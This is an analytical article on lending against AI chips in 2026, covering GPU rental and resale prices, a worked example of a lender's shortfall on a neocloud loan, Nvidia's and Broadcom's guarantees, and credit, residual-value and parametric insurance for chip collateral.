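Long contracts, which matter more to lenders than hourly prices, also showed signs of weakness. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* summarises a report by the technology site The Information, in which an executive at a company that runs AI models for others said some multi-year rents had fallen 30–40% within weeks. At an event for trading computing contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. This evidence comes from one executive and one event, so it may exaggerate the change. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices had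 fallen less, by 10%.

| Chip | Source of the price | Period in 2026 | Rent per hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | Ornn | 30 May to 21 June | $6.11 to $4.22 | −31% |
| B200 | Silicon Data | Early January to 16 September | $4.40 to $5.73 | +30% |
| B200 | Ornn | 8 to 24 November | not given | −8.8% |
| B300 | Liquid Compute | End of October to 24 November | $7.72 to $7.19 | −7% |
| B300 and GB300, on contract | SemiAnalysis | October to November | not given | −10% |
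| Blackwell, small groups | SpaceX's asking price | Late November | $15–15.50 to $10–12 | −20% to −35% |

The fall in May and June described in finanzen.at's *Sinkende GPU-Spotpreise werfen Fragen zur Bewertung der NVIDIA-Aktie auf* (2026) lasted only three weeks, and the market recovered. The November fall may prove just as temporary, and it is hard to measure because the price trackers disagree. Ornn's data showed the B200's price up 120% for the year by October, while Silicon Data's showed it up only 30% by mid-September. *Is AI Computing Power Becoming a Commodity?* (Belt and Thomas, 2026), an article for the consulting firm BCG, explains that trackers collect and adjust prices differently, so their prices for the same chip on the same day can differ considerably.

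IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports that Musk said in early December that rents were rising for large groups of chips with fast networks and falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000. He was trying to rent capacity at the time, and SpaceX also sells it. If he is right, small neoclouds face a weaker market than average rents indicate. An American buyer pays $770,000 to $1.2 million for a server with eight B300s, so the $100 million in the example loan would buy about 700 to 1,000 chips, well under 5,000.

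In September, Silicon Data put the B200's resale price at 158% of its launch price. 聯合新聞網's *不折舊還愈用愈值錢！輝達B200 GPU目前殘值竟比原價高58%* attributes this mainly to scarce supply and steady demand. Older chips had lost value more slowly than many people had predicted. The H100 had lost a little less than half of its original price and the A100 about three quarters, according to *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin. ИИ-ускорители Nvidia B200 сейчас продаются дороже* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT.

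The new export rule then brought more used chips onto the market. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs specialist who saw an unusually large number of installed chips, especially B300s, come up for sale outside China. An eight-chip B300 server cost about $3 million inside China, several times the American price, but a lender could not legally sell there. Barkr advises lenders to lower their estimates because export controls exclude Chinese buyers, and says valuations often omit this.

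### What Barkr's figures rest on

Barkr values art, private jets and AI chips for lenders. The Financial Times cited one of its studies before the study was published, and Realtid gives the main results. Barkr still values a system with eight H100s at roughly the $320,000 it cost new. If the supply of computing power catches up with demand, the system would keep about two thirds of that value after one year and be worth around $30,000 after six. This is close to losing a third of its value every year, which would leave about $28,000 after six years.

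The published accounts do not explain how Barkr modelled those six years or say who, if anyone, paid for the study. Barkr's April 2026 report gives more detail on how the firm tracks current prices. Barkr combines public listings with private sales records and compares each chip model only with itself, so that the arrival of expensive new models does not look like a general price rise. Its index rose from 100 in July 2024 to 118.2 in March 2026. Listings show asking prices, though, and a lender selling in a hurry may have to accept less.

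Barkr also argues that rents are a poor guide to resale prices, because H100 rents fell 60–70% from their 2024 peak while its index reached a record. It compares chips to container ships, whose prices move less than freight rates do. The dates weaken this argument, because the index begins in mid-2024, when H100 rents had already fallen from over $8 to $4.77 on Zeoli's figures. Used H100 prices also fell after the 2023 shortage, from more than $40,000 each to between $25,000 and $30,000 by April 2026. Rents had been rising for months when the index jumped 7.65% in March 2026.

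The $320,000 valuation looks high beside other figures. Silicon Data puts the H100 at little more than half its original price. Eight chips come to $200,000–240,000 at Barkr's own April prices, although the rest of the server and a rise in prices since then could explain the difference. On Zeoli's assumptions, eight H100s earn about $96,000 a year after running costs, so a buyer who paid $320,000 for a four-year-old system would need more than three years to recover the money.

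Barkr sells its valuations with a warranty backed by the reinsurer Munich Re, so a valuation that is too high can cost both companies money. But Barkr also has a reason to be optimistic, because it will have more customers if lending against chips grows. The April report includes a supportive statement from an Nvidia executive and names no sponsor.

### Why a seized cluster may fetch less than the quoted price

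Most quoted prices are for loose cards or separate servers, but a lender would be seizing a cluster of hundreds or thousands of chips, cabled together in a building with enough power and cooling. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) argues in *The Second Contract* that owners rarely move an installed rack, because space with power and cooling is scarcer than the chips. When a contract ends, they look for another customer for the same machines. Loan agreements at CoreWeave and two other neoclouds, IREN and Nscale, also stop the borrower from selling its servers in the ordinary course of business. Lenders therefore have few sales of whole clusters from which to work out a price.

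A cluster can be worth more or less than its parts, depending on the site. Barkr values servers in a working data centre with secure power and a long lease well above the same servers in a warehouse. A lender with rights over the chips but not the building may find that the lease is about to end, or that the landlord wants unpaid rent first. If the chips have to move, some buyers have nowhere to put them. The large Blackwell racks are especially difficult to place because few older data halls can power and cool them. Separate eight-chip servers are easier to sell than the racks, and Barkr's early sales data suggest they sell about four times as fast as single cards.

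A cluster also depends on the people who run it. McNulty writes that its engineers know which racks overheat and which cooling loops are unreliable, but seldom write this down. If they leave when the neocloud fails, a buyer has to discover the faults again and will probably offer less. The lenders of a $5 billion loan to Musk's AI company xAI have the right to take over its Colossus cluster of 200,000 chips and rent it to others until they are repaid, but they would need a team that could keep it running.

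The most serious problem is that other lenders may be selling at the same time. Neoclouds are the main buyers of used AI chips, according to Hashrate Index, so a wave of neocloud defaults would also remove many of the buyers. A buyer also needs data centres, and Princeton CITP says most companies that have them already own chips and may be trying to sell some. Amazon, Google or Microsoft could afford to buy then, but they would have little reason to pay more than the lowest price a desperate seller would accept.

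### The shortfall on the example loan

Suppose the chips in the example loan lose a third of their value every year, and a forced sale costs the lender another 20% through a lower price, fees and the expense of testing and moving the machines. The annual decline follows Barkr's scenario for the H100, which started from a four-year-old system at a time of scarcity. We assume it applies to new chips, but they might lose value faster or more slowly. The 20% is also an assumption, because there are too few forced sales to measure it.

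| End of year | Still owed | Value of the chips | Proceeds of a forced sale | Shortfall | Proceeds if prices hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60m | $66.7m | $53.3m | $6.7m | $80m |
| 2 | $45m | $44.4m | $35.6m | $9.4m | $80m |
| 3 | $30m | $29.6m | $23.7m | $6.3m | $80m |
| 4 | $15m | $19.8m | $15.8m | $0 | $80m |

The shortfall is largest after two years, when the chips have lost more than half their value but the neocloud has repaid only 40% of the loan. If prices hold, the lender recovers the full balance in every year, even after the cost of the sale, and the surplus goes to the borrower or its other creditors.

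Small changes to the assumptions make a large difference to the lender's loss. If the chips lost a quarter of their value each year instead of a third, a sale would raise $60 million after one year and $45 million after two, and the lender would lose nothing. The lender would also lose nothing at any year-end if prices held for one year and then fell by a third annually. Barkr's April report describes chips losing 30–40% of their list price in the first year and then keeping a fairly steady value for two to four years. On that path, with a first-year fall of 35%, the lender would lose $8 million on a sale after one year and nothing on a later sale.

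A later collapse in chip prices could still be expensive for the lender if it were deep enough. RenewEconomy's *Spitting chips* predicts that supply will catch up with demand around 2028, and that prices for older chips will then fall towards the cost of running them. Buyers would pay very little for a chip that earned no more than its running cost. If the example chips reached that point by the end of the third year, the lender could lose most of the $30 million it was still owed. The forecast for 2028 is rough, as its author acknowledges, and if the collapse came a year later, repayments would have halved the amount at risk.

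The figures in the table also assume that the neocloud defaults just after making a repayment, but borrowers more often default by missing one. If the neocloud missed its second repayment, it would still owe $60 million, and selling the chips for $35.6 million would leave a shortfall of $24.4 million instead of $9.4 million, before any unpaid interest.

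## Nvidia's own guarantees and the lenders' demand for more

A lender that could lose $24.4 million on a $75 million loan will want someone else to bear part of the loss, as Nvidia already does in some deals. Nvidia may promise to rent computing capacity that a neocloud cannot rent out, to pay part of a customer's data centre rent after a default, or to cover part of the loss if chips or a building fall in value. By late October 2026 its guarantees came to as much as $118 billion, and it had promised up to another $32 billion in rent. Lenders were still asking for more, which may be one reason Nvidia approached insurers.

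### Renting what a neocloud cannot rent out

Under a rental backstop, Nvidia promises to rent a neocloud's unsold capacity at prices agreed in advance, usually for six years. The neocloud can rent its chips to anyone else, for any length of time and at any price, but the backstop guarantees it a minimum income. In exchange, Nvidia gets a share of any rent above that minimum.

In Nishball and colleagues' example for a GB300 chip, the first-year market rent is $6.75 an hour and Nvidia's floor is $3.68. The neocloud keeps the first $3.68 and shares the other $3.07 with Nvidia. If Nvidia's share is 40%, it gets $1.23 and the neocloud keeps $5.52 in all. The table shows two other cases on the same terms.

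| Rent from other customers, per hour | Nvidia pays | Nvidia receives | Neocloud keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.75 | $0 | $1.23 | $5.52 |
| $4.50 | $0 | $0.33 | $4.17 |
| No customer | $3.68 | $0 | $3.68 |

The floor falls over the six years and averages $2.36, which the article puts at the low end of what neoclouds can negotiate. In the article's model, a neocloud that rents out its chips for a year at a time earns an annual return of 25.4% with Nvidia's backstop and 40.7% without it. The higher figure is largely theoretical, because few neoclouds could borrow the money for such a project without the backstop.

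If Nvidia ended up as the only customer, its rent would still cover the neocloud's debt payments, which is what matters to the bank. But the neocloud's return would be about zero or slightly negative, so its owners have a strong reason to keep looking for other customers.

In its August 2026 quarterly report, Nvidia (2026) put these commitments at $36 billion, with most payments falling between 2027 and 2030. The amount shrinks as other customers take up the capacity. It had fallen to $32 billion by the end of October, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*.

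A rental backstop still leaves the lender with a large risk. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told analysts in November that the company's support takes effect only if the neocloud builds and delivers the capacity. If a neocloud goes bankrupt and its servers stop running, Nvidia has nothing to rent. The insurance Nvidia discussed in September could pay in that case.

### Guaranteeing what chips will be worth

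A residual value guarantee is a company's promise to cover some or all of the shortfall if equipment or a building is worth less than a stated sum. In chip financings, the guarantor usually pays only if the lenders have leased the chips to someone else or sold them and the proceeds don't cover the whole debt, according to Insider.gr, which carried a Bloomberg report on the guarantees in August 2026.

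Meta was the first large AI company to use this structure, for data centres that it leases itself. One deal financed its Hyperion site in Louisiana with about $27 billion of debt. Meta has to pay under the guarantee only if it leaves the 20-year lease early, so it largely controls whether that happens.

Broadcom has much less control because it guarantees chips that Anthropic leases. In June 2026, it guaranteed about 85% of Project Big Sky, a $35 billion financing led by Apollo and Blackstone. It guaranteed a little under three-quarters of Project North Star, a $63 billion financing in October. These percentages come from a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times.

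On North Star, Broadcom pays only if a sale recovers less than 72.5% of the remaining debt, so the lenders bear the first part of any loss. The guarantee on Big Sky allowed the safest portions of its debt to earn an investment-grade rating.

Analysts at the research firm CreditSights compare such a guarantee to selling a put option, which gives its holder the right to sell something at a fixed price. The potential payment falls quickly because borrowers usually repay chip debt within about five years.

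### The Ohio campus

Nvidia's largest guarantee supports OpenAI's leases on a campus that the developer SB Energy is building in Pike County, Ohio. It covers what Nvidia calls "land, power and shell", meaning the site, its electricity supply and the buildings, but not the computers or their chips.

The Wall Street Journal had reported that Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for the campus. Nvidia's shares fell 5% the next day, and the company then halved its initial commitment, according to Hindustan Times. In August 2026 it signed guarantees capped at a combined $105 billion.

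OpenAI needs the support because it has no investment-grade rating and the leases last 20 years. In return, the campus will use almost only Nvidia equipment. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* estimates that equipping the campus once would bring in $150–200 billion in sales, and that OpenAI could replace the equipment several times over the 20 years. Nvidia is risking up to $105 billion for the chance of several times that in revenue. The danger is that OpenAI stops buying equipment at the same time as it stops paying rent.

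The guarantees take effect one building at a time, across nine buildings. Nvidia expects the first to open in its fiscal year 2029, which begins on 31 January 2028. Its exposure will grow as each building opens and shrink as OpenAI pays the rent. Each guarantee covers only defined portions of the rent and power payments, plus a set amount of the building's value, and ends early if OpenAI gets a high enough credit rating. Nvidia also has the option to support another 3.8 gigawatts on top of the first 4.25.

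A default would not lead to an immediate payment. Perera (2026), who studied the signed guarantee for the first building, found that the landlord has to notify both OpenAI's subsidiary and Nvidia. The subsidiary then has time to pay. After that, Nvidia may pay in its place but does not have to. Nvidia also has time to check the landlord's claim and may choose how to remedy the default.

Perera also points out that the landlord can sell the building and keep the right to Nvidia's payments, as long as the buyer agrees in writing to give up that right. A bank that lent to the buyer could then hold a building with a bankrupt tenant while Nvidia paid the previous owner. No landlord is known to have done this, but lenders can't assume that a guarantee on a property protects everyone with money in it.

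Nvidia gives similar, smaller guarantees for data centres that neoclouds rent. In August these came to $3.5 billion. They help a neocloud find space for its chips, but they protect its landlord, not the lender that financed the chips.

### The $500 billion plan and the meaning of 25%

On 10 August 2026 Nvidia announced a plan to extend this kind of support to loans for its chips. It had signed memorandums of understanding with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR, which would set up pools of money for AI developers, neoclouds and other companies that wanted to use Nvidia's equipment. The aim was to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors. Nvidia (2026) said the partnerships still depended on final agreements.

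People who spoke to the Wall Street Journal said that the memorandums were only a few pages long and did not oblige any of the firms to raise money, and that the $500 billion figure was not meaningful. Nvidia had spent months discussing guarantees with some of the firms when Broadcom's first deal with Anthropic appeared in June. Jensen Huang was reportedly furious and wanted a bigger deal soon. At one stage he considered a $1 trillion partnership.

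In its August blog post, Nvidia offered "a residual-value support mechanism for up to 25% of an opportunity". The Journal takes this to mean 25% of a project's cost. Reuters calls it a residual value guarantee of no more than 25% but doesn't say what the percentage applies to. Neither explains whether Nvidia would pay the first part of a loss or, like Broadcom, only the part beyond a certain point.

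In the example loan, the borrower had bought $100 million of chips and still owed $60 million when it missed its second repayment. The chips sold for $35.6 million, leaving the lender $24.4 million short.

| Possible meaning of the 25% | Nvidia pays | Lender loses |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia covers losses up to 25% of the project's cost | $24.4m | $0 |
| Nvidia covers losses up to 25% of the remaining debt | $15.0m | $9.4m |
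| Nvidia pays a quarter of any loss | $6.1m | $18.3m |
| Nvidia tops up the sale price to 25% of the remaining debt | $0 | $24.4m |

A guarantee like Broadcom's for North Star would top up the sale price to 72.5% of the debt, or $43.5 million. The guarantor would pay $7.9 million and the lender would lose $16.5 million. Nvidia's 25% guarantee could therefore be worth more to this lender than one like Broadcom's, or it could be worth nothing.

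Broadcom's version looks better for the lender in a worse crash. If the chips sold for only $5 million, the lender would lose $16.5 million under Broadcom's version, compared with $30 million under the most generous version of Nvidia's offer.

Nvidia's wording fits a limit based on the size of the whole deal. But Nvidia also calls the support "substantially lower" than in other chip financings in its blog post, and the Journal compares the 25% with Broadcom's 85% as if both measured the same thing. If they do, Nvidia would pay only after the chips' resale value fell below a quarter of the debt, which would explain why lenders were so unimpressed. The final agreements should show what the 25% measures, but Nvidia had not announced any by early December.

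### What the totals count

Published totals for Nvidia's exposure differ because they count different promises.

| Total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $108.5 billion | The $105 billion Ohio cap and $3.5 billion of guarantees for neoclouds' data centre leases, as reported in August |
| $118 billion | All of Nvidia's infrastructure guarantees at the end of October |
| $150 billion | The $118 billion of guarantees and $32 billion of neocloud commitments |
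| $230 billion | The Ohio cap and $125 billion of possible support under the $500 billion plan |

The best figure for the guarantees Nvidia has actually given is $118 billion, which Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026) describes as the maximum gross exposure. The Ohio cap had not changed since August, so Nvidia's other guarantees must have grown from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion in three months. Nvidia normally gives the details in its quarterly report, but it missed the 4 December filing deadline.

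Adding the neocloud commitments gives a better idea of what Nvidia could owe if AI demand collapsed. The $230 billion is what the Ohio cap and the $500 billion plan could total if Nvidia guaranteed the full 25% on every dollar. Nvidia has not promised that amount, because no deal under the plan exists.

All these figures are maximums. Nvidia had made no payments under its guarantees by 17 November, according to Perera, and most of the Ohio payments could fall due only in the 2030s and 2040s. Nvidia reported a profit of $65.3 billion for the quarter to October, and at that rate it would earn the $118 billion in less than two quarters.

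In a slump, though, the profit would shrink and other bills would remain. Nvidia has committed $390 billion to its own suppliers, including $203 billion for its next fiscal year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. If neoclouds stopped buying chips, Nvidia might have to pay both for components it could not sell and for capacity nobody wanted to rent.

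### Credit tightens from October to December

The lenders' objections became public on 1 October. Three banking sources told Reuters that Nvidia might have to guarantee every deal in its plan, unless an investment-grade customer's payments covered the debt. Demand to finance the deals was still high. One source expected tens of billions of dollars of early loans to have both strong guarantees and customer contracts. Nvidia did not say whether it would offer more.

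By mid-November none of the partners had put money into the plan, and people involved told the Wall Street Journal they did not expect a first deal before 2027. Investors had become more wary of AI borrowers with weak credit ratings since August. They wanted guarantees above 25%, but Nvidia had begun to cut back on guarantees, partly because Kress was sceptical.

CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale had meanwhile effectively lost the ability to sell bonds, one of the main ways neoclouds raise money, according to The News International's *Nvidia in talks to back Nscale's $45bn Anthropic deal*. They could still get some loans tied to strong customers, such as CoreWeave's loan backed by Meta's contract, but at higher margins.

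Nscale, a British neocloud, needed money especially urgently. Anthropic had agreed in August to rent space at Nscale's planned campus in West Virginia for $45 billion, but could withdraw if Nscale did not find the money to build it by a certain date. Nscale had lost $1 billion in the first half of the year on revenue of $141 million. Nvidia, which owns part of Nscale, was in talks to guarantee billions of dollars of the construction debt, but the two companies had not signed anything. The guarantee would cover the building rather than the chips. If Nscale stopped making construction payments, Nvidia would step in temporarily and help find a new buyer and tenant for the building.

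The loan for Zankore, the Indonesian company, shows that even a promise from Nvidia did not always satisfy banks. The five-year loan was priced at 330 basis points over the benchmark, and Nvidia's rental backstop would have lasted six years. The banks had thought the loan was safe from the American crackdown on Chinese companies renting chips abroad, because the customers were American financial technology firms. But the lead banks now needed clearance from Washington, and Zankore had not approved the final financial model. Hindustan Times does not say whether these obstacles mattered more than the unsettled backstop, so the delay is not clear evidence that lenders had lost faith in Nvidia's guarantees.

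Huang's resignation on 12 November raised the question of whether the guarantees would continue. Kress became interim chief executive, and on 17 November she told analysts that Nvidia was looking closely at which companies it wanted to help, and that land, power and shell would probably be among its top priorities. That would help neoclouds find space for their chips but would do little for the lenders who financed the chips. Shares in Nebius and IREN still rose more than 10% after the call, and CoreWeave's rose 9%, probably because investors had feared that Nvidia would stop its support completely.

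Marc Rowan, the chief executive of Apollo, said on television the same day that many neoclouds would lose access to capital if Nvidia stopped acting as a guarantor. Rowan had an interest in saying so, because Apollo would take less risk on its loans if Nvidia guaranteed more of them. But the closed bond market and the lack of any deal at 25% support his claim.

Huang returned on 23 November, six days after the board ruled out his return. Nvidia has not said whether he will keep to Kress's stricter approach.

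Lenders also had to consider whether Nvidia's own credit might weaken. S&P warned that it might lower the company's AA rating because of problems with its management and governance. AA is seven steps above the lowest investment-grade rating, so the guarantees would still have value after a small cut, but loans that depend on them could become more expensive. A cut would also remind lenders that they are relying on one company.

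*Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) reports that on 4 December Nvidia disclosed serious weaknesses in its internal controls, which made an earlier audit of those controls unreliable. Managers had failed to report personal relationships and to pass on the results of earlier complaints. Nvidia said none of this had caused errors in its past accounts, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verschiebt SEC-Bericht*. A lender that depends on Nvidia for up to 20 years has reason to care how well the company handles conflicts of interest, even though the weaknesses do not directly concern its guarantees.

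### Is this circular financing?

Critics call Nvidia's support circular financing. Nvidia invests in a customer or guarantees its debts, the customer uses the money to buy Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia records a sale. Sales look healthy as long as Nvidia keeps supporting its customers. If those customers fail, Nvidia could lose future sales and the value of its investments at the same time as it has to pay the debts it guaranteed.

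Nvidia rejects this description of its deals. Kress said in August that "we're not making loans" and that independent investors assess each deal for themselves, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter*. Nvidia also says that OpenAI will pay the lease on the Ohio campus.

The charge is less serious if many people want the computing power, and the rental market suggests they do. Kress said some customers had renewed long rentals of chips from the H100's generation at up to twice the original price, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other very large cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data centre sales that quarter, and most of them do not need Nvidia's help to pay.

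This evidence is weaker for the other $47.5 billion, which includes sales to neoclouds and grew much faster. Neoclouds collect much of their rent from AI developers, and Nvidia has put roughly $50 billion into the leading developers, so some of that rent may come from money that Nvidia supplied.

Nvidia's accounts give a rough idea of how large this effect could be. In the six months to July 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $177.8 billion and spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies. If all the money spent on shares had gone to customers who used it to buy Nvidia's products, it would have paid for 24% of sales. The true share should be lower, because some of the companies were not customers, and those that were also spent money on other things, such as salaries and electricity. But this calculation leaves out chips that customers bought with loans Nvidia had backed, so the total share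 of sales that depended on Nvidia's support could be above 24%.

Kress is right that a guarantee is not a loan, but it can transfer much of the same risk. When a bank sizes a loan as if Nvidia were the only customer, it is mainly assessing Nvidia's credit, even if it decides independently. The lenders' refusal to accept 25% is better evidence of independence, because it shows that they won't accept just any terms Nvidia proposes for financing its customers.

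A small guarantee from Nvidia leaves outside investors with most of the risk, so they have a reason to check whether a neocloud can repay. They have much less reason to check if the guarantee is 85%. Giving lenders the larger guarantees they want would therefore make Nvidia's plan more like the circular financing it was supposed to replace.

Nvidia's ties are closer in Ohio, where it supplies the chips and guarantees part of OpenAI's rent. On the day it agreed to the guarantee, it also paid $1.5 billion in advance for shares in SB Energy, the landlord's parent company. OpenAI may well pay its rent for 20 years, but if it doesn't, Nvidia would lose money in several ways.

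CreditSights argues that such guarantees make booms and busts more extreme, because they cost almost nothing while demand is strong and come due when customers default and equipment prices collapse. This seems the most convincing part of the charge, because it holds even if today's demand is real, as long as demand falls before the debts are repaid.

### What insurance could change

Insurance could help Nvidia or its customers' lenders, depending on its role in a deal. Suppose a neocloud buys $100 million of chips and Nvidia would normally promise to cover up to $25 million of the lender's losses. If an insurer made that promise instead, Nvidia would have no exposure and the lender would have about the same protection. This would please shareholders who worry about Nvidia's guarantees, but it would not give lenders the additional protection they want.

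The insurer could instead cover another $25 million of losses after Nvidia had paid its share. The lender would then have up to $50 million of protection and might lend to a neocloud it would otherwise refuse. Nvidia would sell more chips without increasing its own guarantee on the deal. Its total exposure to neoclouds could still grow if the insurance led to more deals, each with its own 25% guarantee.

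Nvidia could also keep giving guarantees and buy insurance against having to pay them. Lenders might prefer this, since they could still claim directly from an AA-rated company. The insurance would reduce Nvidia's likely losses but not its maximum gross exposure, which is calculated before subtracting anything an insurer might pay back.

The lenders' demands in the autumn point towards the version with extra cover, which would also require the most from insurers. If the plan reached $500 billion, Nvidia's 25% would be $125 billion, while support at the level of Broadcom's October guarantee would be about $362 billion. To fill the whole gap, insurers would have to provide about $237 billion of cover, roughly ten times the $24 billion in premiums that Swiss Re expects from all data centre insurance in 2030.

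## How the insurance would pay and what it would cost

The credit insurance that Nvidia discussed would pay only after a default, while residual value insurance can pay without one. Barkr already sells lenders a third kind of protection, a warranty that pays if collateral sells for less than Barkr said it was worth. These contracts can pay very different amounts on the same loan in the same slump.

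### What triggers a payment

Credit insurance of the kind Nvidia discussed would follow a simple formula:

**Payment after a default = debt − sale proceeds − deductible**

The payment can't fall below zero or exceed the policy's limit. If the example neocloud defaults just after its second repayment, it owes $45 million and the chips sell for $35.6 million, which leaves the lender $9.4 million short. With a deductible of 10% of the debt, the lender covers the first $4.5 million of the loss and the insurer pays the remaining $4.9 million.

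The limit matters more when the shortfall is larger. Suppose the limit is $10 million and the neocloud defaults on the second repayment, leaving a shortfall of $24.4 million. After a $6 million deductible, $18.4 million remains. The insurer pays $10 million of that, so the lender loses $14.4 million in all, including the deductible.

An insurer would probably want to count rent from new customers as well as sale proceeds, as guarantors in existing chip financings do.

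Broadcom's guarantee for Anthropic's chips uses the same formula with a deductible equal to 27.5% of the debt. On the example loan, the guarantee would pay nothing after the second repayment, because the sale price is above 72.5% of the $45 million owed. Observer reports that Broadcom can also take over the lease or, under certain conditions, sell the equipment back to its original seller at a fixed price. An insurer might want similar rights so that it could rent the chips out until prices recovered instead of paying for a loss when prices were lowest, though it would need to hire a company to run them.

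Residual value insurance replaces the debt with an agreed floor:

**Payment on the agreed date = floor − market value − deductible**

To protect the example lender fully at the end of the second year, the floor would have to be well above the $45 million debt, because a forced sale raises only 80% of the chips' market value. A floor of $56.3 million would be enough. If the chips were then worth $44.4 million and the policy had no deductible, the insurer would pay $11.8 million, whether or not the neocloud had defaulted.

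Credit insurance without a deductible would pay $9.4 million in the same market, but only after a default. If the chance of default at that point is 5%, the average payment is about $0.5 million. Claims on the residual value policy would therefore cost the insurer about 25 times as much, which is a good reason for Nvidia to have looked at a policy that also requires a default.

The residual value policy is more useful to the owner of the chips, though. A neocloud that was still paying its debts could spend the $11.8 million payout on newer chips. A lender would want the contract to require that the payout go to the lender first, because otherwise the neocloud could spend it and default a few months later.

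Someone also has to decide what the chips are worth on the agreed date. A parametric policy avoids disputes over that value by paying according to a published figure, such as a price index, rather than the policyholder's own loss. Arbol, best known for parametric weather insurance, launched such a policy for the residual value of AI chips on 19 November 2026 (Willard, 2026, *Arbol launches parametric insurance for GPU residual value risk*).

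Parametric policies can pay quickly, but the index may not match the policyholder's loss. An index of separate servers could hold steady while a large liquid-cooled rack became almost impossible to sell because no nearby data hall could take it. The choice of index also matters because prices for the same chip can differ widely between existing trackers.

### Barkr's warranty

Barkr's warranty compares the sale price with an earlier valuation:

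**Payment after a default = warranted value − sale price**

In February 2026, USD.AI announced that this warranty would cover all its new loans. The company raises money from holders of a dollar-linked cryptocurrency and lends it against AI chips. According to *USD.AI & Barker Launch Insured GPU Loan Coverage* (2026), the warranty protects "net 80%" of the collateral's assessed value, which covers 100% of the debt because USD.AI lends at most 80% of that value.

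The announcement spells the valuer's name Barker, while the company's April report and the Financial Times spell it Barkr. They are almost certainly the same firm. Both value art and other luxury assets as well as chips, both have the same insurance from Munich Re, and Thomas Galbraith appears as chief executive of one and founder of the other.

The claim of full coverage depends on when Barkr values the chips. Barkr says it values them throughout the life of a loan. If the warranty is based on the latest valuation, a general fall in chip prices would also lower the warranted value, and the warranty would cover only Barkr's error in estimating the new price. The announcement is also ambiguous about the 80%. It says in one place that Barkr pays the gap between the sale price and its valuation, and in another that the coverage is 80% of the valuation.

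The table applies the possible readings to a default just after the second repayment, when the debt is $45 million and the chips sell for $35.6 million. It assumes Barkr valued the chips at their $100 million purchase price when the loan began and at $44.4 million just before the default.

| What Barkr warrants | Warranted value | Barkr pays | Lender loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the original valuation | $80m | $9.4m | $0 |
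| All of the latest valuation | $44.4m | $8.9m | $0.6m |
| 80% of the latest valuation | $35.6m | $0 | $9.4m |

In the first row, the payment stops at the lender's actual loss. In the last row, the lender gets nothing because by then the debt is slightly more than the chips are worth. The announcement's reasoning still holds if the debt must stay below 80% of each new valuation. But the neocloud would then have to repay an extra $9.4 million by the end of the second year, when falling chip prices had probably already hurt its business. A lender could reasonably want this rule, though it may cause some of the defaults it is meant to protect against.

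Munich Re backs the warranty through aiSure, its insurance against errors by AI systems. Musselwhite (2026), in *USD.AI & Barker launch insured GPU loan coverage backed by Munich Re*, names Munich Re's subsidiary Great Lakes Insurance as the reinsurer. Munich Re's case-study page, *insure ai*, says the arrangement covers Barker's liabilities under its warranty. Munich Re therefore insures Barker, the valuer, and a lender's claim is against Barker, which is a small company. The lender would want to know whether it could collect from Munich Re directly if Barker went bankrupt or broke the terms of its own policy.

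Neither company has published the maximum total Munich Re would pay. Another product built on aiSure gives a rough idea of the sums reinsurers accept for new AI risks. *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) reports initial coverage of up to 15 million dollars or euros for a developer whose AI performs badly. That would cover the $9.4 million shortfall on the example loan but not the $24.4 million one. It would be far too little for any of CoreWeave's loans, though Barkr's limit may be higher.

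There is no public record of a claim on a chip loan under Barkr's warranty. By February, Barkr had helped value about $2 billion of collateral of all kinds, and USD.AI described its chip lending only as "millions". Chip prices then rose for most of the year, so even a poor valuation would rarely have led to a claim.

### The newer insurance companies

Forward Compute, American Compute and Matcha sell or plan to sell residual value insurance for AI chips. Matcha, founded in San Francisco in 2025, guarantees a minimum resale price for servers so that their owners can borrow against them, according to Coverager's *Matcha Holdings*.

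The published accounts of the three companies do not name an insurer, give a coverage limit or mention a claim. A start-up is unlikely to have enough money to cover a fall in the value of several thousand servers, so it may design the policy and find customers while an established insurer takes the risk. A lender can't judge whether the policy would pay in a slump without knowing who that insurer is.

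EPOKA, which resells and maintains used computer equipment, offers its own guarantee instead of insurance. Its *Residual Value Option* advertises "100% downside protection" for leased equipment and cites more than 35 years of data on used hardware. A reseller has an advantage over an insurer because it already knows buyers for the machines. But if used-equipment prices fell, its own stock would lose value just as its guarantees came due.

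Insurance for loans backed by AI chips is too new to have a standard form. Lenders can fairly routinely buy residual value insurance on aircraft and railway carriages, but Friedman, in *FluidStack and the GPU Financing Problem*, describes every deal for AI chips as bespoke. Negotiating each policy separately adds legal and valuation costs, which weigh most on small loans.

### The expected cost of claims

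To price credit insurance, an insurer starts with the average claim. Suppose the example neocloud has a 5% chance of defaulting each year, always just after making that year's repayment. Without a deductible, the insurer would pay $6.7 million if the default came after the first year, $9.4 million after the second, $6.3 million after the third and nothing later. The average claim would be about 5% of the total of these amounts, or $1.1 million.

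The debt outstanding is $75 million in the first year and falls by $15 million a year, so the yearly amounts add up to $225 million. Dividing $1.1 million by $225 million gives 0.5% a year, or 50 basis points. This ignores that a loan can default only once, but correcting for it barely changes the result.

The insurance looks cheap compared with the difference in loan margins between strong and weak borrowers. CoreWeave paid 225 to 325 basis points more on its May and August loans than on the Meta-backed one in March. On the example loan, that gap would cost $5.1–7.3 million over five years. A neocloud would buy the insurance if it could close the gap for $1.1 million.

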